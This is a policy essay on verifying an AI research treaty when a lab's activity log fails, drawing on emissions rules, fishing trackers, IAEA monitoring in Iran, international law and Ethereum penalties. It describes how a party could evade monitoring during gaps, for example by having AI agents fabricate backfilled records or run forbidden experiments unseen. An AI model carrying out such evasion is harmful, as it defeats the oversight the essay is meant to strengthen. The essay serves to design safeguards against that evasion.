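### Unfavorable estimates for power plants

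American power plants measure their own emissions, and when a monitor fails they must report an estimate for the missing hours. Plants need a permit for every ton of sulfur dioxide they report, so a high estimate costs them money. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* makes the estimate less favorable as the monitor's record gets worse. For sulfur dioxide, the rules are:

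| Monitor's availability | Short outage | Longer outage |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: the average of the hour before and the hour after | The 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or that average if it is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: the average of the hour before and the hour after | The 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or that average if it is higher |
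| 80% to 90% | The highest of the last 720 valid hours | The same |
| Below 80% | The maximum potential concentration for the plant | The same |

The 90th percentile is the level that the plant stayed at or below in 90% of those hours. Plants with pollution controls can use lower values in the two worst categories if they show the controls were working during the gap. A treaty could similarly reduce the charge for a gap if independent evidence showed what the chips were doing.

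Plants calculate availability over their previous 8,760 hours of operation, so hours when the plant is shut do not count, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*. A treaty should do the same, because a site could otherwise raise its availability by logging idle time. If a site's chips ran for only 10 days out of 90 and the log missed 21.6 hours of that work, its availability would be 99% over all 90 days but only 91% over operating time.

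The rule in the first row of the table would be dangerous in a treaty. A plant burning the same fuel at the same rate probably emits about as much during a short gap as just before and after it. But a research site can switch to a forbidden experiment when the log stops and return to ordinary work before it restarts, so the records on either side of the gap can't be used to infer what happened during it.

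Mu and colleagues propose filling gaps in air monitor records with readings from other monitors within 20 miles. Their estimates explain 81.4% of the variation in fine particle pollution, but they could fill only 38.6% of the missing values because the rest had no monitor close enough. A research site has no comparable neighbor to estimate from, so a treaty has to set an assumption about what happened during a gap.

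The strictest assumption is that every unlogged chip-hour went to prohibited research. Suppose the treaty lets a party spend 100,000 chip-hours on restricted experiments every 90 days and prohibits anything beyond that. The site has logged 65,000 when its log fails for 12 hours. Following the American model, the charge could depend on how reliable the log has been:

| Log's availability over 90 days of operation | Charge for each missing hour | Charge for 12 hours | New total |
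|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | Actual use according to the power meter: 2,500 chip-hours | 30,000 | 95,000 |
| 97% to 99% | The busiest hour of the past month: 3,400 chip-hours | 40,800 | 105,800 |
| Below 97% | Every chip at full capacity: 4,000 chip-hours | 48,000 | 113,000 |

The same failure puts the other two parties over the limit but not the party with a reliable log. Nobody has to prove why the log stopped. A party also gains nothing by hiding restricted experiments from the log, because their chip-hours count toward the limit either way. Ordinary work counts toward the limit only if it is unlogged.

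Unfavorable estimates for missing records can protect a limit on the amount of research but not a ban on a particular kind. If the treaty banned some kind of research completely, a charge of even one chip-hour would put an honest party in breach every time a disk failed. The drafters would then have to tolerate some small amount, so they would again need to choose an allowance. A party with 35,000 chip-hours left could also accept the charge and use the gap for banned research.

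### Fishing vessels with broken trackers

Fisheries authorities require a substitute record instead of an estimate. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1766* (2025), which has applied since January 10, 2026, an EU vessel whose tracking device fails is subject to these rules:

1. The master must report the vessel's position at least every four hours, by any available means of communication.
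2. If the master misses a report, the vessel must either send the data immediately or return to port.
3. A vessel in port cannot leave until the authorities confirm that the device works. They can make exceptions, for example when a repair is delayed.
4. If the authorities receive no automatic data for 12 hours, or the manual reports do not arrive, they must alert the master. After more than three such lapses in a calendar year, they must have the device checked and investigate whether anyone has tampered with it.

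American practice is similar. NOAA Fisheries' *Manual Position Reporting Requirements for U.S. Vessel Operators in the Pacific Islands* requires reports every four hours from purse seiners, which encircle fish with a net, and every six hours from other vessels. If a vessel fails to report, officials can order it back to port until its tracker works. Another rule in the Code of Federal Regulations gives the enforcement office more discretion. The office can tell a vessel with a failed tracker to stop fishing, stow its gear, return to port or send regular reports. Such discretion is acceptable when a government supervises its own fleet, but in a treaty between rivals each order to stop work would start a dispute, so the rule should be automatic.

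A research site could also send its reports by hand. The root hash in a checkpoint is only 32 bytes, or 64 hexadecimal characters, so staff could read it over a satellite phone if the site's normal connection failed. This would be better evidence than a fishing vessel's manual report, because reading out a hash commits the party to particular records, while a vessel's master can make up a position. The method works only if the log itself is still running.

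### Stopping work that cannot be logged

Under an EU rule, a vessel must stay in port until its tracker works. This is close to a halt rule, under which covered work stops whenever it cannot be logged. At a research site, a gatekeeper could enforce a halt rule by releasing chips only in exchange for a receipt.

The halt rule is attractive because a gap no longer gives the party any research time. The verifier can limit the harm without first finding out whether a failure was deliberate, and the party has a strong reason to keep its log running. Drafters would not need to agree on how much secret research to tolerate.

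The halt rule would also interrupt research by honest parties. If the site's log were available 99% of the time, the site would lose 54,000 chip-hours of research every 90 days. Frequent short failures would waste more time because work would have to restart after each one. If each of the about 526 checkpoints that the site would miss in a year stopped work for ten minutes, and restarting took another 20, the site would lose 263 hours, or 3% of its working time. Halting research is much less dangerous than shutting down an aircraft in midair, because a training run can save its progress and stop. If the same chips also run services for the public, the rule should apply only to the research.

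Sabotage is a more serious objection. A rival could slow a laboratory down without breaking into its computers, by cutting the cable to the verifier or overloading the log. IPng's Gouda log was overloaded in 2026, apparently without malice. Much of the excess traffic came from the networks of two hosting companies. Van Pelt complained to them, and they passed the complaint to their customer, but about 400 submissions a second kept coming. A research site's log could avoid that problem because it would not accept submissions from the public, but its outside connections would still be exposed. If the rule depended on signed receipts, the verifier could also stop the work by refusing to sign them.

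A short local buffer removes much of this risk. The site would keep its records on a sealed device that signs each one as it arrives, and the rule would distinguish between a failure to record and a failure to deliver:

| What fails | What the agents may do | Work exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Save their progress and stop within 10 minutes | Up to 1,670 agent-hours with no record |
| Delivery by every route | Continue for 1 hour, then stop | Up to 10,000 agent-hours that the party might rewrite |
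| Delivery by the normal connection only | Continue for up to 24 hours if staff phone in a checkpoint every hour | Up to 10,000 agent-hours at a time that the party might rewrite |
| The log and the power meters together | Stop within 10 minutes | Up to 1,670 agent-hours with no record |

Most missed checkpoints would then not cause a halt, because the connection would usually recover within the hour. If recording failed four times in 90 days, agents could do at most about 6,700 agent-hours of unrecorded work, roughly 3% of the amount a 99% allowance would permit. An attacker would have to cut every connection, including the satellite phone, to stop the site for long. Several recipients should be able to accept the phoned checkpoints, so that a hostile verifier could not stop the work by refusing to answer.

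The buffer can cover only as long as the verifier is willing to trust a device inside the party's own building. Storage is not a constraint, because an hour of records at one kilobyte each takes up about 600 megabytes. A party that had broken the seal could cut its own connection repeatedly and gain an hour for editing each time. Any hour without a delivered checkpoint should therefore count against the party's gap allowance, even if the records arrive later.

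A broken log cannot show that the agents stopped, so the verifier would have to check the power meter. If the log fails at 12:10, power use should have dropped by 12:20. If the chips are still running at full load at 13:00, the party has broken the halt rule, even if the log failed by accident.

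## Restoring knowledge after a gap

An allowance or a halt rule can limit how much work goes unlogged, but once logging resumes, the verifier still has to decide what to believe about the missing hours. The monitored party will usually offer backfill, which is records delivered after a gap to cover it. Nuclear inspectors ask whether such records restore continuity of knowledge, their term for an unbroken basis for saying what a state did with monitored material or equipment.

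### What backfill can prove

Suppose the invented site's checkpoints stop after 12:10 and resume at 18:10. The verifier misses 35 checkpoints, and the site does 60,000 agent-hours of work during the gap. When the connection returns, the party delivers about 3.6 million records for the period and signs a checkpoint that covers them.

Records covered by the 12:10 checkpoint are safe. If the outage also delayed the contents of last week's records, the verifier can check them against the old root whenever they arrive. But a record may lawfully enter the log up to an hour after the event, so the 12:10 checkpoint may omit events since 11:10. The period in doubt can last seven hours, an hour longer than the gap in checkpoints.

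For later events, the value of the backfill depends on what the party had to fix while the gap lasted:

| Safeguard during the gap | What the verifier can prove afterwards | What the party could have rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| None | The log up to 12:10 is unchanged | Every record of the six hours |
| Staff phone in a checkpoint every hour | Each hour's records existed by the end of that hour | Up to an hour of records at a time, before each call |
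| A sealed recorder at the site signs each record | Each record existed when the recorder signed it | Nothing the recorder had signed, if the seal held |

Without any safeguard, the backfill shows only what the party says at 18:10. The new checkpoint stops the party from changing the records later, but it has already had six hours to fabricate them. AI agents would make that easy. If 1,000 of the site's 10,000 agents each invented ten records a minute, they would produce 3.6 million in six hours while the other 9,000 did forbidden work.

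The verifier can still test whether the site had enough computing power to do more than the recorded work. Suppose an independent power meter shows that the chips did 15,000 chip-hours of work during the gap. The verifier picks some of the backfilled experiments at random and reruns them. Large training runs often don't repeat exactly, so the parties would have to agree beforehand on how close a result must be. If the results match and the records account for nearly all of the 15,000 chip-hours, little computing time is left for a hidden project. A party could defeat this test by running ordinary experiments on unlogged machines in advance and presenting them as the work of the missing hours. It would need a second set of chips and a planned outage, which is much harder than inventing records after a real failure.

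A sealed recorder, like the local buffer that a halt rule would need, gives the party no time to fabricate records, because it numbers each record on arrival and signs it together with the hash of the previous one. It has its own clock, battery and signing key, in a case that shows whether anyone has opened it. By 12:10 the recorder has numbered 7.3 million records since midnight, and by 18:10 the total is 10.9 million. Inspectors examine the seal and check that the backfill contains every number in between. Removing a record would leave a gap in the numbers, and inserting one would break the chain of hashes.

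Even so, the verifier learns only about activity that the recorder captured. The recorder also has to survive until inspectors arrive, and the party has to let them in, neither of which was assured in Iran.

### Recordings that inspectors could not see

Under a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran limited its nuclear program and accepted more monitoring than its ordinary safeguards agreement with the IAEA requires. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped the extra monitoring on February 23, 2021. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) describes a compromise the agency and Iran had reached two days earlier. The agency's cameras and other instruments would keep running for up to three months, and the recordings would stay in Iran under IAEA seal. If Iran returned to the deal, inspectors could use the recordings to recover continuity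 of knowledge.

The arrangement soon became uncertain. In May 2021 Iran and the IAEA agreed to continue it for a month, but Iran then wrote that it had not extended the understanding and had only decided not to erase the data for up to a month. After June 24 the agency had only informal indications that the instruments were still running. Instruments that do not regularly transmit to Vienna need servicing at least every three months, and that limit passed in late August. A new arrangement on September 12 let inspectors replace the instruments' data storage at various sites (Davenport 2021, *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*).

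Sealed recordings can preserve evidence through a political dispute, but inspectors cannot use them to detect violations promptly. Iran's ran for 472 days, until June 2022. In that time the invented research site would do about 113 million agent-hours of work. According to *UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt' on missing Iran data* (Khera, 2021), Iran would release the recordings only after the United States lifted sanctions, so evidence about its compliance became part of the bargaining.

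A party to an AI treaty could likewise withhold its records, even if neutral custodians abroad held encrypted copies. If only the party had the key, the verifier could no more read those copies than a memory card sealed in Tehran. The treaty could require the party to split the key among five custodians so that any three could open the records on the agreed date without its help. The party would then have to trust that no three of them would open the records early.

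### The missing storage unit at Karaj

On June 23, 2021, an attack that Iran blames on Israel hit a workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran. The workshop made parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iran removed the four IAEA cameras there. When inspectors next saw them, on September 4, one was destroyed, one was severely damaged and two appeared intact. The IAEA recovered the storage from three cameras and sealed it without examining it. The destroyed camera's storage and recording unit were missing from its remains.

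An unnamed Iranian official said that the sabotage had destroyed the storage device too, according to Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA’s Account of Camera Memory at Iran’s Nuclear Site*. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told reporters in December 2021 that he doubted this and found the disappearance "very strange". An explosion that destroys a camera can also destroy its memory, but it would normally leave fragments, so their absence makes the Iranian account doubtful without disproving it.

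The agency lost more knowledge in the following months than it had lost with the missing unit. Iran turned inspectors away from Karaj once in September and twice in October, when they came to install new cameras. It said it was investigating whether the attackers had used the old cameras, an idea that Grossi rejected. Davenport reports that officials told The Wall Street Journal that Iran had made parts for about 170 centrifuges at the site since August. The newspaper reported no evidence that Iran had diverted the parts to a secret program, but the agency could not verify that production had resumed or count the parts.

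A laboratory that suffers a break-in could likewise blame the verifier's recorder and refuse to have another. The suspicion might be sincere, since an intruder could get in through any device connected to a research network. The IAEA offered to let Iran examine the cameras with agency officials present, and Iran accepted replacements at Karaj in December 2021, six months after the attack. A treaty should set out such a procedure in advance, with a deadline of days. It should also require a second recorder in another building, so that one explosion or fire cannot destroy the only copy.

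Grossi said the agency would use "analysis, projections, modelling" to reconstruct what had happened at Karaj, since it knew the workshop and its equipment well. IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) reports that the agency could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge about the production of two centrifuge parts, rotor tubes and bellows, but could still check whether Iran's declarations agreed with all the other information it had. Unsealed backfill at a research site likewise allows, at most, a check for consistency. The party's account may match the power meter readings and the records from before and after the gap, but other accounts may match them too.

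Seals on the machines themselves can make footage unnecessary. Iran later moved the Karaj equipment to Natanz. According to Crisis Group, the IAEA confirmed that the machines there were under its seal and therefore not operating. The agency could confirm this without seeing any recordings. During a long outage, a research site could likewise let inspectors seal its chips. From then on, the verifier would have no missing work to reconstruct.

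### How the centrifuge gap became permanent

On June 8, 2022, Iran told the IAEA that 27 of the agency's cameras, along with other instruments beyond those its basic agreement required, had to be removed. Grossi estimated that if the agency could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks, and the existing recordings stayed under seal, it might still be able to check Iran's declarations against those recordings. After a longer interruption, he said, it would need much stricter measures.

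The equipment was not back in place in time. In September 2022, Grossi said that closing the gap would require Iran to supply complete and accurate records, and the agency to apply extra safeguards and establish whether the recordings it already had under seal were complete and accurate (IAEA, 2022). Even then, he expected considerable difficulty in confirming Iran's stocks of centrifuges and heavy water, which is used in some reactors. Three years later, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) stated that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about these stocks, and about centrifuge parts and uranium ore concentrate, and would not be able to restore it.

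Late access cannot repair this kind of loss. Suppose inspectors knew of 1,000 centrifuge rotors when monitoring stopped. Iran later declares that it made 500 more and shows them 1,500. The count matches the declaration, but it would also match if Iran had made 700 and hidden 200. Without a record of production, inspectors don't know how many rotors there should be.

### Uranium after the 2025 strikes

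Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites between June 13 and 24, 2025. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month, and on July 2 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The agency's last estimate, for June 13, put Iran's enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kilograms, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%, close to the 90% used in weapons. Grossi said that amount could be enough for as many as ten bombs (Liechtenstein, 2025, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*).

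The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about the declared uranium at the bombed sites, but does not describe this loss as permanent. The agency wanted Iran to send a special report on the material's current status, which the agency would then verify. Five months after the attacks Iran had not sent the report, so the agency had long since missed its one-month goal for detecting a diversion.

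Iran let inspectors into several undamaged sites in the autumn of 2025. Further American and Israeli attacks began on February 28, 2026, and the IAEA again stopped its work. By June, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency could not report the current size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, and its best estimate was still the one from June 13, 2025.

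In November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. Iran said talks on resuming inspections could not go ahead while the US president was threatening new attacks (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*). Iran also worried that information about its program would leak. At a meeting of the IAEA's board on November 19, Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

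Iran's fear has a basis, because a list of where its surviving uranium is stored would help anyone planning another attack. But a government that had moved some of the uranium to a secret site could claim the same fear. The agency cannot tell which motive matters more, and 17 months without access leave the same gap in its knowledge either way. A government might similarly refuse to show inspectors its chips and models after a cyberattack or a strike on a data center.

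Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors who eventually enter it will have no earlier inventory to compare with what they find. An AI treaty should therefore require an inventory before a new site starts work.

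### How inspectors closed the gap at Chernobyl

The IAEA recovered much better from a gap in Ukraine. Russian forces occupied the Chernobyl nuclear site on February 24, 2022. The next day, Ukraine told the agency in a special report that it had lost control of the nuclear material there (IAEA 2022). On February 27, the agency's instruments at the site stopped transmitting to Vienna.

The Russian forces left on March 31, and inspectors reached the site on April 26. The IAEA says they re-established continuity of knowledge by verifying the nuclear material over two days. Technicians also added satellite links. The IAEA's *Update 74* (2022), from early May, reports that the agency had recovered the data from all its unattended instruments at the site, even though transmission had been down for two months.

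The agency therefore had both a physical check of the material and recordings from the missing period. The Russian radiation stations that stopped sending data in 2019 also later supplied the missing recordings, but these alone could not show why the stations had stopped. At Chernobyl, the cause was publicly known, and Ukraine had strong reasons to help inspectors.

The site was also easy to check because its reactors had shut down long before and its spent fuel was in storage. There was no production to reconstruct for the two-month gap. A busy research site is much more like the centrifuge workshop at Karaj.

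At Zaporizhzhya, a working Ukrainian nuclear plant under Russian occupation, some checks could not wait. When operators move spent fuel into heavily shielded casks, inspectors must be there to verify the contents, because the casks may never be reopened. Inspectors must also check a refueled reactor's core before operators close it. Two refueled reactors stayed open from July 2022, when their annual checks became overdue, until inspectors came in September.

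Training an AI model produces a series of saved versions, and laboratories normally delete most of them to free up storage. After an outage, a laboratory should have to keep every version from the missing period until the verifier has examined it. Otherwise the verifier will have only the finished model, which shows much less about how the laboratory made it.

### A fresh inventory of a research site

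When nobody can recover the missing history, the remedy is to re-baseline, which means taking a fresh inventory and monitoring from there. In *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, proposes that agency teams help Iran recover its uranium and sort it by composition and enrichment. Inspectors could compare the results with their records from just before the attacks on Iran, which include a count of tagged storage cylinders.

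The work would be slow and dangerous because the rubble would contain unexploded bombs and toxic uranium compounds. Some of the uranium may have scattered, so a shortfall would not prove that Iran had hidden any. The most sensitive part of the stockpile, the uranium enriched to 60%, is also small. Rauf estimates that it could fit in 16 or more cylinders, each about a meter long and 12 centimeters across. But if inspectors found and measured all of it, they would no longer need to know where it had been.

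A research site has four things that inspectors could check after a gap:

| Item | Check | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Count them and compare serial numbers with the last inventory | What the chips did during the gap |
| Stored models | Hash every model file and compare the hashes with those in the log | Copies that someone deleted or took away |
| Code | Compare it with the last version that a checkpoint covers | Methods that someone stored elsewhere or remembers |
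| Energy use | Compare a sealed meter's total before and after | What the computing was for |

Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium. If the last inventory listed 4,000 chips and inspectors now count 3,950, the party has to explain the missing 50. The count would also show whether chips had moved to an undeclared site and stayed there, but not whether they had left for a week and come back.

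Inspectors can sometimes learn more from a stored model. Suppose they find one with no training history in the log and estimate that training it took about 40,000 chip-hours. In a six-hour gap, all 4,000 chips running at full capacity could have provided only 24,000. Unless the estimate is badly wrong, at least part of the training happened at another time or on other machines. If the estimate were 10,000 chip-hours, the party could have trained the whole model during the gap.

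The energy total is especially valuable because it covers the missing period, even without minute-by-minute readings. If each chip-hour takes one kilowatt-hour, including cooling, and the meter has advanced by 15,000 kilowatt-hours, the site did about 15,000 chip-hours of work, which inspectors can compare with the backfill. At Karaj, a similar meter recording each machine's running time could have let inspectors calculate an upper limit on production even with the cameras gone.

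All these comparisons need a recent inventory from before the gap. A treaty could have each site record the serial numbers of its chips and the hashes of its models and code in the activity log every week. If the log failed, inspectors would be looking for changes made during the gap and, at most, the week before it.

### What an inventory cannot find

A careful measurement can reveal that uranium has left a site, but copying a model leaves the original file in place with its hash unchanged, so an inventory would not reveal the copy. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Network counters might show a copy sent over a cable, but not one carried out on a drive.

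An idea is even harder to find. A better training method may take only a few lines of code, which a researcher can read and remember. If agents discovered such a method during a six-hour gap, the party could erase every file and still pass the inventory. Three months later, it could have an agent appear to discover the method in a fully logged experiment.

The verifier might notice that the discovery came too easily. If improvements of a certain size usually follow about 200 failed experiments in the log and this one follows three, the verifier would have reason to ask questions, although researchers do sometimes get lucky. A careful party would stage failed experiments first. This would use computing time and delay its use of the method at the logged site, but it could use the method immediately on any secret machines.

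Closer monitoring after a gap could make it harder for a party to reuse hidden results. For example, the party might have to open its records after one day instead of 30 and let inspectors question its researchers about new methods. An honest laboratory with a failed disk would also lose some of its secrecy, so the length of the closer monitoring should depend on how much work the gap left unexplained. A party whose sealed recorder had survived might face no extra monitoring.

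It would be hard to say how long closer monitoring should last after a gap. If other laboratories would find the party's method within three months, three months of closer monitoring would cover most of the time the party had an advantage. But if the party had secretly used the method to build better research agents, those agents could make further discoveries, which inspectors would have little chance of distinguishing from ordinary progress.

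## Penalties for silence and late records

The penalty for a gap in the log falls on honest parties whose equipment fails as well as on parties with something to hide. If the penalty is too low, a party can accept it in exchange for time to do unrecorded research, and if it is too high, honest parties will be better off outside the treaty.

### A lower and an upper bound

A party that is thinking of cheating would gain G from a violation that nobody sees because the log is down. It would face a penalty P for the gap itself. If someone discovers the violation another way, perhaps through a defector, which has probability q, the party would also face a larger penalty S for a proven violation. The gap penalty deters the party if P + qS is greater than G.

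An honest party never pays S, but it pays P whenever its log fails for long enough to use up its gap allowance. Suppose this happens n times a year, and being in the treaty is worth V a year to the party. It will stay only if nP is less than V. Together, the two conditions give a range for the penalty:

```
G − qS  <  P  <  V / n
```

For example, suppose a hidden violation is worth $100 million to a party, the penalty for a proven violation is $200 million, and the chance of discovering it by other means is 20%. The expected cost of discovery is $40 million, so the gap penalty must exceed $60 million to deter the violation. If the treaty is worth $50 million a year to an honest party that has one penalized outage every five years, the party will accept a gap penalty of up to $250 million. Any gap penalty between $60 million and $250 million meets both conditions.

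If the same honest party has two penalized outages a year, it will accept no more than $25 million, and no penalty works. The table shows two ways to restore a workable range and one case that is much worse.

| Case | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| One outage every five years | $60 million | $250 million |
| Two outages a year | $60 million | $25 million |
| Two a year, but a 45% chance of discovery by other means | $10 million | $25 million |
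| Two a year, but a halt rule cuts the gain to $50 million | $10 million | $25 million |
| One every five years, but the gap could bring a lead worth $10 billion | $9.96 billion | $250 million |

Better equipment, better outside evidence and shorter gaps therefore do more than a harsher penalty can. In the last case, an honest party would accept the necessary penalty only if the treaty were worth about $2 billion a year to it. Daley makes the related point that monitoring cannot create an interest in restraint that the parties do not already have.

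The dollar figures are invented, and no government could value a lead in AI research this precisely. Because a party chooses when to cheat, the penalty has to exceed the largest gain that a gap in its log is likely to bring during the treaty's life. That gain may come when a laboratory is close to a breakthrough.

### Why silence must cost more than disclosure

The lower bound applies to a party that has not yet cheated. A party that already holds incriminating records must choose between opening them and staying silent. It may not have planned the violation, since agents could run a forbidden experiment without anyone at the site intending it. In the example, opening the records costs $200 million. Staying silent costs P plus a 20% chance of paying $200 million, so the party will open the records only if P is at least $160 million. A penalty of $100 million would deter a planned violation,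 but hiding an unplanned one would still be cheaper than opening the records.

Drafters could narrow the difference by setting a lower penalty for violations that a party reports itself. With a gap penalty of $80 million, silence costs the party $120 million. A $110 million penalty for a self-reported violation would make reporting cheaper than silence and still exceed the $100 million that the violation brings in. The reduced penalty has to lie between $100 million and $120 million, which leaves a thin margin.

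A penalty that grows until the party hands over its records is more robust. If it rises by $10 million a day, silence becomes more expensive than disclosure after 16 days. But a party that has really lost its records cannot hand them over, so it needs another way to stop the penalty growing, such as admitting inspectors and giving them its repair records.

The strictest rule would treat a party's lasting refusal to release records as proof of the worst violation they could show, so withholding them would never leave the party better off than disclosing them. General international law is less strict.

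### What a court may infer from silence

The leading case began on October 22, 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, killing sailors. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. Britain argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them, but any direct evidence was on Albanian territory.

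The court held in ICJ (1949) that a state's control over its waters does not by itself show that it knew what happened there or shift the burden of proof. But the state may have to explain what happened, and cannot simply answer that it knows nothing. Because the injured state often cannot obtain direct proof, the court allowed it "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

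The circumstantial evidence against Albania was strong. The nearest mine lay only 500 meters from the coast, and laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours within sight of Albanian lookout posts. Albania was watching the channel closely and had fired toward British cruisers that May. When British minesweepers found the mines, Albania protested the minesweeping but not the mines, and it opened no inquiry. The court held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5. It rejected the more serious charge that Albania had arranged the minelaying with Yugoslavia, because the evidence fell short of the certainty such a charge required.

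The verifier of the invented site could build a similar case from the power meter, the timing of the gap and the party's behavior afterwards. It would need much better evidence than a silent week. In the earlier Bayesian example, the chance of cheating after such a week was 87%, even with very reliable logs. That might justify an inspection, but it leaves too much doubt to support a finding that the party had done forbidden research.

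The court was also cautious when Britain, pleading secrecy, refused to produce naval orders that the court had requested. Albania claimed that the ships had been on a mission to observe its defenses, but the court declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the ships had actually done. A laboratory that withheld records as trade secrets could cite this part of the judgment. Drafters who want the verifier to assume the worst about withheld records should therefore write that rule into the treaty, since states can agree on stricter rules than the general law provides.

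The court also ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by collecting evidence by force. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy had swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent. Britain argued that the mines might otherwise disappear. The court accepted Albania's failure to investigate as an extenuating circumstance for Britain, but still found the sweep unlawful. A verifier that hacked into a site to copy records before someone deleted them would probably face the same objection.

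### When an outage is a legal excuse

A state that blames an outage for a missing or late record is, in legal terms, pleading force majeure. Article 23 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) allows this excuse when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, makes it "materially impossible" to meet an obligation. The excuse fails if the state's own conduct contributed to the situation or if the state had accepted the risk. Courts and governments treat most of the articles as a statement of existing law, although the articles are not a treaty.

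Most logging failures would not qualify:

| Claimed cause | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A disk fails and there is no spare | No excuse, because disk failures are foreseeable and preventable |
| A cable is cut and staff do not use the satellite phone | No excuse, because delivery was still possible |
| The log collapses after the operator ignored alarms for two weeks | No excuse, because the operator's conduct contributed |
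| An earthquake cuts every connection for a day | Probably excused for that day |
| A foreign attack destroys the log and its backup | Perhaps excused, unless poor security contributed |

The state that relies on the excuse has to prove it. This rule suits activity logs because the monitored party holds the alarms, repair orders and broken parts. The verifier would first have to prove that the records were missing, and the monitored party would then have to prove why. A treaty could also state that each party accepts the risk of power cuts, equipment failures and overloads, which would leave only disasters and attacks open to dispute.

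Iran has used almost the same words as Article 23. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said safe access for inspectors to the bombed nuclear sites was "materially impossible". In November, four Western governments replied that Grossi, the agency's head, had repeatedly found no current technical reason to keep inspectors out, according to Murphy.

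Even if the sites are too dangerous to enter, Iran has a separate duty to report on its nuclear material. It may not know how much of its uranium survived, but it could report what it does know. An AI treaty should likewise consider separately whether a danger excuses each duty. A fire might keep inspectors out of a data center for a week, but the state could still say what was running there and let custodians release their copies of the records.

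### Material breach and countermeasures

If the excuse fails, the other parties can respond in two ways. The first is to suspend or end the treaty, which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, allows after a material breach. A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a treaty between two states, such a breach by one lets the other suspend or end the agreement, in whole or in part. If the treaty has more than two parties, ending it for everyone generally requires the agreement of every party except the offender, although a state that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.

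One missed checkpoint is clearly not a material breach, but a year of silence almost certainly is. Drafters should define how long a gap must last to count as one, for example 30 days without records or access. They could also count repeated shorter gaps, since the International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the articles on responsibility, notes that several omissions can together amount to one wrongful act. However, ending the treaty over a material breach is a poor penalty for a party that wants to escape monitoring.

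The second response is a countermeasure, in which the injured state withholds something it owes the offender. It must be intended to bring the offender back into compliance, and it must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. These conditions limit deterrence, because a proportionate response to a missing report may be worth far less than the $60 million in the example, and a state cannot lawfully use a countermeasure as punishment. The parties would therefore have to agree in the treaty to any penalty large enough to deter.

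### Ethereum's graded penalties

Ethereum, a blockchain whose validators deposit money as a stake, has one of the most precise scales of penalties for silence. The table applies the rules it adopted in May 2025 to a validator that has deposited 32 ether, the network's currency, and assumes that validators have staked 36 million ether in total.

| What the validator does | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
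| Goes offline for a day while most others keep working | 0.0015 ether |
| Goes offline for a day while more than a third of the stake is offline | 0.05 ether |
| Stays offline for a week in that situation | 2.3 ether |
| Stays offline for three weeks in that situation | Nearly half the deposit |
| Signs contradictory statements, alone | 0.06 ether, and expulsion |
| Does so along with 1% of the stake | 1 ether, and expulsion |
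| Does so along with a third of the stake | The whole deposit |

An Ethereum validator loses little by being offline as long as the others can carry on without it. When more than a third of the stake is missing, the network can no longer finalize transactions, and the penalty for each offline validator rises with every round. Contradictions are provable, and they draw the highest penalties when many validators contradict themselves together, as they would in an attack. In May 2025 Ethereum cut the fixed fine for a lone contradiction from 1 ether to about 0.008 ether, partly so that operators could combine many small deposits without risking a huge fine for one mistake. The rest of the 0.06 ether that a validator loses for a lone contradiction comes from penalties while it waits to leave.

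A treaty could copy Ethereum's principle of penalizing failures more heavily when they happen together. If all five of a party's sites go silent in the same week, the unrecorded work is more dangerous than if they had gone silent at different times, because agents at one site can build on what agents at another have done. A shared network fault can also cause simultaneous gaps. Ethereum penalizes those too, which gives operators a reason not to depend on the same software or hosting company. Parties to an AI treaty could respond to such a penalty by giving each site its own connections and log software.

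A penalty that grows with the length of the gap can work even when an honest party has two outages a year. Suppose the $100 million violation needs a gap of 20 hours, while honest outages last about one hour each. A charge of $4 million an hour would cost the cheater $80 million, more than the $60 million needed to deter it. The honest party would pay $8 million a year, well below the $50 million that the treaty is worth to it. Chrome retires failing logs without judging intent, but a retired log is easy to replace.

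Under the hourly charge, an honest party whose database took two weeks to repair would owe more than $1.3 billion. To avoid this, the treaty would need either a maximum charge, which a cheater could exploit, or some way to excuse genuine long failures.

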